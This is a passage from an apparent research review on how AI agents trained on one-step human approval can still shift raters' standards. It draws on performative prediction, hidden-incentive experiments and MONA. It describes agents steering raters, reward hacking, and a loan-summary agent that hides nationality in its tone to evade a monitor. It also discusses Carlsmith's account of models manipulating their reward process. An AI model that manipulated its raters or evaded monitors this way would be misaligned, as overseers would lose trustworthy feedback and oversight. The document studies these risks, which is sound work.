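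The drift also continues only if the rater keeps preferring more than expected. If this preference, $b$, shrinks by 0.1 for every unit of displacement, the rater settles at about 1.4 with the backward pull. Without the pull, the same shrinkage stops the rater at 5 instead of letting the drift continue without limit. A preference for *less* than expected would push the standard the other way. A penalty elsewhere in the score would also restrain the drift, for example if overconfident notes made raters miss bugs and the raters noticed.

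MacGlashan and colleagues' dog-training experiment gives some support to the basic idea that expectations follow the agent. But it measured nothing like $\alpha$ or $\rho$, and there is no particular reason to think the true rule is linear. The model shows that drift without reward is possible under fairly ordinary assumptions, but we would need data from real raters to know how common or how large it is.

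### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A branch of machine-learning theory deals with the same loop on a larger scale. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. Their first example is a bank that estimates a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and thereby makes default more likely. If a model has parameters $\theta$, its use produces data with distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it produces:

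$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Organizations usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues formalize this as *repeated risk minimization*, where each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns the same model again.

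The rater fits this scheme if the company retrains the agent only after the rater has got used to the current version. When the agent writes at a fixed level $x$, the rater's displacement settles at $m=0.8x$, and retraining then moves the agent to $0.8x+0.5$. Over successive rounds the displacement rises from 0.4 to 0.72 to 0.98 and approaches 2.0. At 2.0, the agent writes at 2.5, which is also the rater's favourite level, so retraining changes nothing. Retraining less often slows the drift, but the displacement still approaches 2.0.

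Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ (strong convexity), and its slope must change at a rate of at most $\beta$ (smoothness). For squared error both equal 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. The rater has $\varepsilon=0.8$, so each round's shift is 0.8 times the one before. Without the backward pull, $\varepsilon$ is 1, every shift is as large as the last, and retraining never converges.

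Retraining may not converge if any one of the conditions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. A rater who tired of confident notes as soon as they became common could similarly make an agent alternate between writing them and avoiding them.

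Convergence can also be hard to recognize. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this literature, explains that retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so practitioners stop once updates fall below a threshold. A slow drift can pass this check from the start. If the agent follows the rater after every rating, its notes never change by more than about 0.01 at a time, so a team with a threshold of 0.02 would call the system stable on the first day, with nearly all of the displacement still to come.

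### Stable points that are not good ones

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model may do better on the data that its own use would produce. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one of the example's two mirror-image cases, the forecast probability of heads is $\tfrac12+\theta$ and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu+\varepsilon\theta$. The stable forecast has $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, while the forecast with the lowest performative risk has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

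With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, the stable forecaster predicts a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecaster predicts 83%, and the coin lands heads about 77% of the time. The optimal forecaster's prediction is further from the true probability, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 versus 0.188) because exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

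The two learners in the rater model differ in the same way. With $c=0.1$, the myopic learner ends at the stable point and displaces the rater by 2.0, while the far-sighted learner reaches the performative optimum by moving the rater to 2.8. "Optimal" in this literature means a low loss on the data the model has brought about, which a model can achieve by steering people.

Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between stable and optimal models. If the loss can't change faster than a rate $L_z$ as the data change, the distance is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$. The bound is reassuring about the loss, but it doesn't limit how far the population ends up from where it began. In the original rater model, with $c=0$, the stable point and the optimum coincide and the loss is zero, even though the rater now gives $-4$ to notes that once scored zero.

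Accurate predictions don't protect against this either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can match the outcomes it induces, even within many subgroups, and still have the highest possible performative risk. The company's approval model might predict its raters' current scores perfectly even after those scores had become a poor guide to code quality.

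### Populations that remember

In the basic version of performative prediction, the data depend only on the model in use now. Raters remember earlier versions too. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, give the population a state $d$ that changes according to

$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is a fixed rule that the people doing the training don't know. A *stable pair* is a state that no longer changes under the current model, together with a model that is the best one for that state. In the rater model the stable pair is an expectation of 2.0 and notes at 2.5.

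Memory makes convergence harder to guarantee. Brown and colleagues require $\varepsilon(1+\beta/\gamma)<1$, where $\varepsilon$ now limits the effect of the previous state as well as the effect of the model. For squared error this means $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, whereas the version without memory requires only $\varepsilon<1$. Their example is a population whose next outcome is $1+\varepsilon d+\varepsilon\theta$, where $d$ is the current outcome and $\theta$ is the model's parameter. Retraining sets $\theta$ equal to $d$, so the next outcome becomes $1+2\varepsilon d$. With $\varepsilon=0.4$ the outcome settles at 5, and with $\varepsilon=0.6$ it grows without limit.

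This guarantee doesn't cover slow raters, who matter most for drift over months. If the agent adjusts after every rating, the rater's update is $0.975m+0.02x$. The rater keeps 97.5% of any displacement from one rating to the next, far more than the condition allows. The rater model still converges because its long memory comes with a weak response to each new note, but the theorem bounds both with a single number. Brown and colleagues' limit on the distance between stable and optimal models also weakens for slow raters, because it contains the factor $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 39 at $\varepsilon=0.975$.

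Brown and colleagues also simulated a bank that retrains its credit classifier while applicants adjust their records to it. They divided the records of 18,357 people into three groups, which responded to the current classifier, the previous one and the one before that. They tried three response strengths. At the two weaker ones, the classifier became highly accurate long before it and the population settled. The rater model is a more extreme case, since approval is perfect from the first rating onwards.

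They are cautious about applying their results because they see no clear way to check in practice whether a population follows a fixed rule, let alone how sensitive that rule is. This problem applies at least as strongly to people who judge code, whose response to an agent may change when they get a new manager or have a bad week.

Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models, and calls a sequence of models stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. Both make stability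 easier to reach, but neither paper addresses whether the population ends up near its original state. If the company retrained its agent on both this week's and last week's ratings, the rater would drift more slowly towards the same 2.0.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

To call a change in a rater influence, one has to know how the rater would have changed without the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build this comparison into a formal framework. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process (MDP), has states, actions, a rule for how actions change states, and one fixed reward function. Their *Dynamic Reward MDP* adds a set of possible "cognitive states" $\theta$, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$, and lets the agent's actions change $\theta$ as well as the outside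 world. A cognitive state plays the same part as the rater state $h$. (The symbol $\theta$ now describes a person. In performative prediction it described a model.)

The framework compares a policy $\pi$ with an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of cognitive states over time. The policy influences the reward if

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

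that is, if the person's cognitive states would have evolved differently, or with different probabilities, without the agent's actions. In the rater model, $m$ stays at zero when there are no notes to read, so the whole displacement of 2.0 is influence. If the company revised its scoring guide in the sixth week, the resulting change would occur under both policies, and the comparison would leave it out.

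Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what inaction means in practice. Without the agent, the ten raters would presumably have spent the three months reviewing code written by people, and would have got used to that. How much of the drift counts as influence depends on whether the right comparison is reviewing human code, reviewing an earlier agent's code, or not reviewing at all.

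They then say that an objective leads to "incentives for reward influence" if *every* policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This definition is broader than the control incentive in MONA's theorem because it deliberately includes accidental side effects. An objective that rewarded only random behaviour would count if random behaviour changed people. By this definition, the rater model contains an incentive for influence even under one-step training, since the only optimal policy displaces the rater, whereas by the definition in MONA's theorem, the one-step learner has no incentive to control later rater states. The definitions differ over whether "incentive" should cover an effect that earns no reward, not over what happens to the rater.

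### Three effects of a shorter horizon

Earlier writers disagreed about whether a short horizon reduces influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects. They mostly assume that the person scores each step from their cognitive state at that step, as a human rater does.

**A shorter horizon rules out some kinds of influence.** If a way of changing someone takes at least $N$ steps, training over fewer than $N$ steps can't discover it. This helps against elaborate manipulation, such as teaching a rater a misleading theory of what makes code good and then exploiting it. It doesn't help against the drift in the rater model, which takes hundreds of ratings but involves no plan, because each note is just the best one for that day.

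**With a shorter horizon, a system can lose more by influencing someone than it gains.** Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, he rates exposure at $-100$ and inaction at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at 100 and inaction at $-100$. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state.

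Exposing Bob to conspiracy theories earns $-100$ over one step, while inaction earns 10. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, and over three they are 100 and 30, so exposure scores higher only from the third step on. A one-step learner that met Bob in his natural state would therefore have no reason to change him and would leave him alone. But if he had already become a conspiracy theorist for some other reason, the same learner would keep supplying conspiracy theories, because they would score 100 at once.

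Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the person's scores after the change can have a higher long-run average than any policy could achieve without the change, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon. Adding $c\,m$ to the rater's score creates a similar situation, because moving the rater lowers the score now but slightly raises every later one.

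**A shorter horizon can leave out the harm that influence does later.** In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a recommender system can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more reward at first, but it makes the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. At horizon one, clickbait is optimal for a user who isn't yet disillusioned. With a longer horizon, the drop in later rewards also counts, and showing news becomes the better choice. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They also warn that a longer horizon might let a system learn how to make users addicted.

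Carroll and colleagues constructed an example that combines these effects. Influence is impossible at a horizon of one, possible but unprofitable from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and unprofitable again from sixteen onwards. They conclude that changing the horizon alone isn't guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence. The examples are tiny and have rewards chosen by hand, so they prove that each effect can occur but don't show how often it does.

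### No incentive to change a rater, and no incentive to leave one alone

The third effect also appears in the rater model if the sign of $c$ changes. Suppose raters who have come to expect confident notes grow tired of the agent and score everything lower. With $c=-0.1$, each unit of displacement lowers every later rating by 0.1. A far-sighted learner therefore writes notes 0.2 less confident than the rater would like, and the rater settles at 1.2. At $c=-0.25$, it writes exactly what the rater expects, and the rater never moves.

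| Effect of one unit of displacement on each later score ($c$) | Displacement by the far-sighted learner | Displacement by the myopic learner |
|---|---|---|
| $+0.1$ | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| $0$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $-0.1$ | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| $-0.25$ | 0 | 2.0 |

The myopic learner displaces the rater by 2.0 in every row. One-step training removes the reward for raising later scores, but it also removes the penalty for lowering them, so the learner has no incentive either to change the rater or to leave the rater unchanged. Whether this makes drift better or worse than under far-sighted training depends on whether a displaced rater is more or less generous, but the drift can happen even if nobody knows this in advance.

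One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare rules out influence directly. It maximizes the person's current scores, but only among policies under which the person changes exactly as they would under inaction. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing. In the rater model, it would require every note to match the rater's starting expectation. That expectation would then never change, but the rater would find every note slightly flat and score it $-0.25$ instead of zero.

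A myopic learner has an incentive to avoid shifting the rater's standards only if the current score includes one. Suppose the approval also included a penalty of $(x-m)^2$ for departing from what the rater expects. The agent would then write notes 0.25 above the expectation instead of 0.5, and the displacement would halve to 1.0. MONA allows this, since the overseer can use foresight when giving approval. But the rater would have to know that their expectations were moving, and mark down the note they currently like best because many more like it would shift those expectations further.

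## How training can come to reward influence that one-step reward hides

In the rater model with $c=0.1$, overconfident notes could raise total approval over several weeks, but one-step training did not favour them. If another part of the training process acts on such totals, it can favour these notes.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, produced this effect in small simulations. They studied *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. For example, a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks can raise its score by predicting better, but also by changing its users, such as by driving away those who are hard to predict. The learners in the simulations were much smaller than current language models. The results show ways a reward for influence can return,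 but not how often it does in real training.

### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

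If performance means total approval over the three months, the rater model with $c=0.1$ contains an incentive to write overconfident notes. One-step training hides this incentive, and training on total approval reveals it. In these terms, MONA hides incentives whose gains arrive at later steps without removing them.

A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, there is too little data, or another incentive outweighs it. So a developer who sees no influence on raters can't conclude that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed.

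They often prefer to hide a learner's incentive to change people's preferences rather than reward the learner for preserving them, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

### Two unit tests

The first test is a prediction problem with two targets and no inputs. Both targets are random numbers that average zero, and the loss is squared error, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target is exactly zero at the next step. If the first target otherwise has variance $\sigma^2$, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next one. A far-sighted learner gains from such predictions if $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25, and a learner fails the test to the extent that it makes them.

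The second test is closer to one-step approval training. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, choosing at each step to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on that choice and on its previous one, which it can't observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | $-1/2$ | $-1$ |
| Cooperated | $1/2$ | $0$ |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating adds 1 to the reward at the next step, whatever the agent does then. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages $-1/2$. The discount factor is zero, so training is supposed to count only the current reward, and the agent passes the test by defecting. Cooperating corresponds to softening a rater, because it lowers the current reward and raises the next one.

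The agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Around this *inner loop* they placed an *outer loop*, a second procedure that adjusts the learning process itself. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and repeats three operations after every interval of $T$ steps:

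1. It measures each learner's performance, here by the reward (or negative loss) on the last step of the interval.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% of learners with copies of learners from the best 20%, including both their parameters and their settings.
3. It randomly changes the settings, here the learning rate.

The learners almost never revealed the hidden incentive in either test without the outer loop, but large populations often did when it was added. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma and found that learners revealed the incentive only when the population was sufficiently large and the interval was short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it. The reward table and discount factor were the same throughout.

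### Selection over a longer time

The inner and outer loops pull the agent in opposite directions. If an agent defects with probability $q$ at every step, its average reward is

$$(1-q)-\tfrac12(1-q)-\tfrac12=-\tfrac q2$$

The first term comes from its earlier cooperation, and the second is the reward it gives up by cooperating now. Each one-step update pushes $q$ up, because defecting earns more reward whatever happened before. But the outer loop compares whole learners, and those with a lower $q$ tend to have higher reward, so it copies their parameters over those of the others.

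To isolate the effect of a longer time scale, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when $T$ was greater than 1. We would expect this result if the outer loop restored some of the later rewards that the inner loop left out.

Population-based training, however, could also produce cooperation at $T=1$, where it judged learners on a single step. An example with five agents helps explain why. All five cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 because it cooperated on the previous step, so the outer loop copies it over a second agent. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 for the same reason, but the original now follows its own defection and earns $-1/2$, so the outer loop copies one defector over the other. Under the same rules,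 one step later both defectors follow their own defections and earn $-1/2$, so the cooperators have the best score and the outer loop starts to overwrite the defectors.

### Correlation with the previous action

Even a single reward contains information about an agent's previous action, because the same policy usually produced both that action and the current one. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating one step ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. This second route to cooperation doesn't need an outer loop.

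Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. With a discount factor of zero, an action's estimate is the average of the immediate rewards it has received. Their agent usually took the action with the higher estimate but chose at random 10% of the time.

Suppose the current action matches the previous one in a share $p$ of the samples, for both actions alike. The table then gives

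$$Q(\text{defect})=p\left(-\tfrac12\right)+(1-p)\tfrac12=\tfrac12-p$$

$$Q(\text{cooperate})=p\cdot 0+(1-p)(-1)=p-1$$

At $p=0.5$, defecting has an estimated value of 0 and cooperating $-0.5$, so the agent correctly prefers to defect. The two estimates are equal at $p=0.75$. At $p=0.9$, the estimates are $-0.4$ for defecting and $-0.1$ for cooperating, so the agent prefers to cooperate, although defecting still earns 1/2 more in each row of the table. The estimates mix the effect of the action with the effect of the state the agent inherited. An agent that could observe its previous action would compare the two choices within one row and wouldn't make this mistake.

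In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Across 30 runs, including these five, it mostly cooperated in 10. The behaviour still appeared when runs lasted 50,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000. But to get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to start the agent as if it had just cooperated and give it one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row for a reward of $-1/2$. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

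The formula with a single $p$ is also a simplification. In the cooperating runs, both estimates stayed near $-0.07$. Given the reward table, this means about 93% of the cooperative actions followed cooperation, and about 57% of the defections followed defection. The agent probably defected in short bursts. The first defection in a burst earned a high reward, the later ones didn't, and the estimate for defecting fell until the agent went back to cooperating.

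### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a less artificial setting, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, the recommender puts an article in the top position, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in that article's topic always grows. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict clicks.

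The experiment consisted of 20 trials, with 20 recommenders in each, both with and without an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps. The audience and its interests drifted in both conditions because the simulation's rules made drift unavoidable. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, both kinds of drift were faster, and users' interests moved further overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

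More accurate recommenders might cause more drift simply because they are more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues also compared outer-loop and ordinary training at equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with more drift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and with less drift at low accuracy. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive the outer loop reveals. If so, a developer who tests for influence with a weak model could get a reassuring result that wouldn't hold for a stronger one.

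The simulation is weaker evidence than the unit tests. It has no separate "honest" behaviour to compare with. Because a narrower audience is easier to predict, it is also hard to separate the causes of accuracy from its effects. The pattern depended on a roughly even mix of users at the start and an audience that changed faster than individual interests did.

### Choosing checkpoints by weeks of approval

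Many of a team's decisions work like an outer loop, though few teams would describe them that way. A team saves *checkpoints*, copies of the model at different points in training, and keeps the one that people rate highest. It tries several learning rates or system prompts and adopts the most successful. If the team measures success by approval over weeks, each candidate's score reflects any effect it had on its raters in that time.

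Suppose the software company has two checkpoints, A and B, that write equally good code. A rater who had never seen either one would give both an average of 6 out of 10. The company assigns five raters to each checkpoint for 20 working days. A does not change its raters' standards. B's notes make its raters slightly more generous, which raises their average score by 0.05 points each day after the first. These numbers are invented.

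| Scores compared | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Average over 20 days | 6.00 | 6.48 |
| Twentieth day | 6.00 | 6.95 |

On the first day, the two checkpoints are equally likely to be chosen. Over the month, B leads by almost half a point. Each checkpoint has only five raters, and some people are more generous than others, but if that generosity varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, B still wins about 93% of such comparisons. B would also tend to beat a third checkpoint whose code deserved 6.3 but which left its raters unchanged. Comparing only the last day's scores, as population-based training does with the last step of each interval, would double B's lead.

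Every update that produced B may have been strictly one-step. Theorem 3.1 still holds for those updates, but it doesn't cover the company's choice between finished checkpoints. The company doesn't need to intend the effect or even know about it. The example does depend on each checkpoint having its own raters, since shared raters would pass some of B's advantage on to A. (Context swapping, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues tested, uses this idea.)

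Selection is stronger when there are more candidates. Suppose equally good checkpoints make their raters more generous or stricter by amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points a day. If the company could measure monthly approval without error and picked the checkpoint with the highest, the winner would on average have raised its raters' scores by the twentieth day by about 0.2 points with two candidates, 0.6 with ten, and 0.95 with a hundred.

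People can only select from differences that already exist among the candidates, and a company might pick just one checkpoint a month, whereas population-based training can select after every step. Choosing settings also gives an outer loop less control than copying parameters, because a setting affects the model only indirectly. Selection by people is therefore probably much slower than selection in the unit tests. But a prompt or setting that people choose can carry over to the next model, even if the company trains that model from scratch.

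The correlation route has an equivalent too. Suppose a softening note loses $k$ points today but raises the same rater's next score by $g$, and that a share $p$ of each rater's notes are of the same kind as the note before. If training averages all scores for each kind of note, the softening kind appears better when

$$(2p-1)\,g>k$$

With $k=0.1$ and $g=0.3$, this happens once $p$ exceeds two-thirds. $p$ is unlikely to be that high if the agent mixes both kinds of note at random, but it very likely will be if one version of the agent writes only softening notes and another writes only plain ones, because $p$ is then close to 1 for raters who stay with one version. The error disappears if the same rater scores both kinds of note for the same bug on the same day, since the rater's current generosity then affects both scores equally.

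### Approval that depends on outcomes

In these examples, later scores affect training through selection or averaging. They can also affect it through the approval itself. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on observed consequences, which MONA forbids.

In the loan task, the agent decides on each application from its own summary alone. In the synthetic data, the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while the sign of their cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. When a Welsh woman and an English woman submitted otherwise identical applications, their summaries gave the same figures, but the English woman's was more negative and questioning. The monitor, which checked for mentions of nationality, found nothing to penalize. MONA agents trained with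 approval from a language model that judged only the summary didn't learn this.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced that approval with a simulated outcome. A frozen copy of a decision-making model made a decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision became the summary's approval. Optimization was still one-step, so the agent had no incentive to coordinate with its own later actions, but it quickly learned to coordinate with the frozen model. It encoded nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, performance fell.

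A human rater could play the same part as the frozen model. Suppose the company lets its raters revise a score two weeks later, when they know whether a redesign worked out. This would make the scores more accurate on many tasks, but the agent has spent those two weeks affecting the rater, so the original action can now influence its own reward through the rater's later state. The same thing can happen over a shorter period when a rater reads the complete run before scoring its individual steps. If ten persuasive notes lead the rater to admire the final result, the rater may give all ten a better score.

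Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task.
2. The overseer predicts whether it would help if the agent carried on, without seeing what the agent does.
3. The overseer delegates this prediction to someone more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market.
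4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or the real environment, and scores the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the result.
6. The overseer lets the agent finish in the real environment and works backwards from the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

The third option can bring back an incentive that one-step training was meant to hide. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary, expect a high reward and bid up the approval, without anyone telling the overseer why. Similarly, if the company asked forecasters how much approval a version of its agent would collect next month, they would predict more for a version that made its raters more lenient. Using that forecast as today's reward would expose the agent to the incentive within a single step. It would be safer to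 ask whether the action will help the code.

There is little evidence about where on this list the problem begins, and Farquhar and colleagues leave that question to future work. In Heath's gridworld runs, the learned approval was one classifier's estimate that an action belonged to intended behaviour minus another's estimate that it belonged to hacking. Those runs showed no strong reward hacking, but this is weak reassurance because they lasted only 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agents had barely learned the task, so they had little chance to learn to cheat at it.

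Developers may also lengthen the horizon on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues describe a variant of MONA that optimizes over the next $M$ steps. In the gridworld, longer horizons made camera-blocking more common, but the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when approval was very noisy. A company whose raters have poor foresight would therefore have a reason to extend the horizon, which would credit each note with some of the later scores it affects.

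### Whether one-step training produces one-step reasoning

MONA changes how training assigns credit, but it doesn't necessarily change how the trained model reasons. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs, and that a one-step learner can likewise learn a policy that works over many steps. They cite Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic optimization in 2020 and warned that a model might learn to do its own optimization. They also accept that a model with a strong "character" might pursue hacks that its training doesn't encourage.

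The objection starts from what a useful agent has to learn. If approval reflects an action's effects next month, then an agent that reliably wins approval has probably learned to think about next month. This can be made exact. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, define the reward

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A far-sighted learner trained on $R$ has the same best policy as a one-step learner trained on $M$, provided the agent can't interfere with the training process. Since the same behaviour is optimal in both cases, one-step training can't by itself rule out long-term planning.

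If the state in the formula includes the rater, the subtracted term also cancels whatever a softened rater would add to later scores. In the rater model, the best attainable approval is $cm$, so the far-sighted learner's reward would have to shrink by $\gamma c$ for each unit of displacement at the next step. A company could make this correction only if it knew how far each rater had moved. One-step training has the same effect without that measurement, so it is still useful even though it is equivalent to far-sighted training with the correction.

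A second objection is that forecasts can persuade raters too. To judge the first step of a redesign, a rater has to imagine what the agent will do next. A rater who can imagine the later notes in detail might already find them persuasive, while one who can't imagine them can't reward plans that depend on that detail. Defenders of one-step training reply that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in a reward for outcomes, since a harmful plan would have to look good to the overseer at every step. Critics answer that these judgements aren't independent, because one mistaken forecast can make every step look good.

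Both sides largely accept that one-step training is unlikely to produce one-step reasoning. They disagree about whether people can judge actions without forecasting their results, and about whether an overseer can remain more capable than the agent. Experiments on raters' memory wouldn't settle either question.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two goals a model might have if it learned to care about reward itself. It might aim to satisfy the reward process in use when it learned that goal, or whatever process will actually evaluate it later. Only the second goal gives it a reason to predict changes in the process and perhaps to manipulate them. Carlsmith tentatively considers the second more likely, because once the process changes, training will work against a model that still follows the old one. When raters' standards drift, training likewise favours a model that follows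 the new standards over one that keeps to the original ones.

Steering raters is different from following them, and one-step training penalizes steering when it lowers today's approval. In the rater model with $c=0.1$, the far-sighted learner gave up 0.04 points per rating to move the rater further. Whether training would remove such a habit depends on what Carlsmith calls *slack*, the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. A loss of 0.04 might be enough to remove the habit if there is little slack, but the habit could survive if there is more. One-step training does not penalize steering that does not lower today's approval.

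Using short episodes to teach foresight may add to the risk. Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even if the training only uses short episodes to induce long-term optimization. MONA seems to fit this description, because its one-step rewards include the overseer's view of how useful an action will be later. The argument is theoretical, and Carlsmith calls for more empirical data on how models trained to seek reward generalize.

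Carlsmith also uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period over which training actually pressures a model to optimize, which can differ from what developers call an episode. Choosing checkpoints by monthly approval can lengthen that period even if the one-step updates stay the same. In the rater model, the learner that steers averages 0.24 points per rating in the long run, and the one that doesn't averages 0.20. The company's monthly comparison would therefore favour steering, even though its daily updates penalize it.

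## Evidence from people who judge or use AI systems repeatedly

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on one-step human approval while also checking whether its raters' standards changed, but this is hard to confirm because such a study could have come from robotics, crowdsourcing research or a company's own testing. A full demonstration would have to show that the agent's output changes its raters, that the changed raters give different feedback, and that this feedback changes the agent. Existing studies cover parts of this loop.

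### The closest experiment

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, came closest. They used CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower collect matching sets of cards on a shared map. The leader was a human and the follower a neural network. The leader typed instructions and, while the follower carried them out, pressed buttons to rate its behavior as good or bad. After each round of games, they retrained the follower on all the feedback collected so far. They set the discount factor to zero, as in one-step training.

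The set-up differed from strict one-step approval in two ways. Leaders often saw where an action had led before they pressed a button. Also, an action that received no feedback was given the reward of the next action that did, up to eight actions later. Suhr and Artzi used this rule to work out which action the leader meant, but it also let feedback on later behaviour affect the rewards for earlier actions.

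Over 11 rounds, workers from a pool of 108 played 3,368 games. The share of instructions the follower carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. The share of actions that received positive feedback rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, and the share that received negative feedback fell from 10.1% to 4.7%.

The workers had changed too. Suhr and Artzi later redeployed the first and last versions of the follower at the same time, without telling workers which one they had. The first version now scored 70.4%, a gain of 3.7 points, although it had not changed. Suhr and Artzi attribute the gain to workers adapting their instructions. Over the 11 rounds, for example, the share of instructions that named several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Experienced workers from the same pool also judged the follower's accuracy, so more lenient judging could explain part of the gain, but probably not much, because deciding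 whether the follower picked up the right card takes little subjective judgment.

This experiment shows that the agent changed the workers and that their feedback changed the agent, but not whether the workers' standards moved. Negative feedback fell by 53% between the first and last rounds, while failed instructions fell by 46%. A fixed standard would produce roughly these figures, but a standard that had moved slightly would fit them equally well. When the first version of the agent returned, the workers could have scored its old moves again to test for a shift. Suhr and Artzi only needed to compare accuracy, because they wanted to separate the agent's improvement from the workers' adaptation to it.

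### Tuning a system to last month's ratings

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same in both waves, but participants did not know it would be repeated. Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues fitted a language-model evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the next six AI ideas for each participant, so participants were judging a system that their own feedback had changed.

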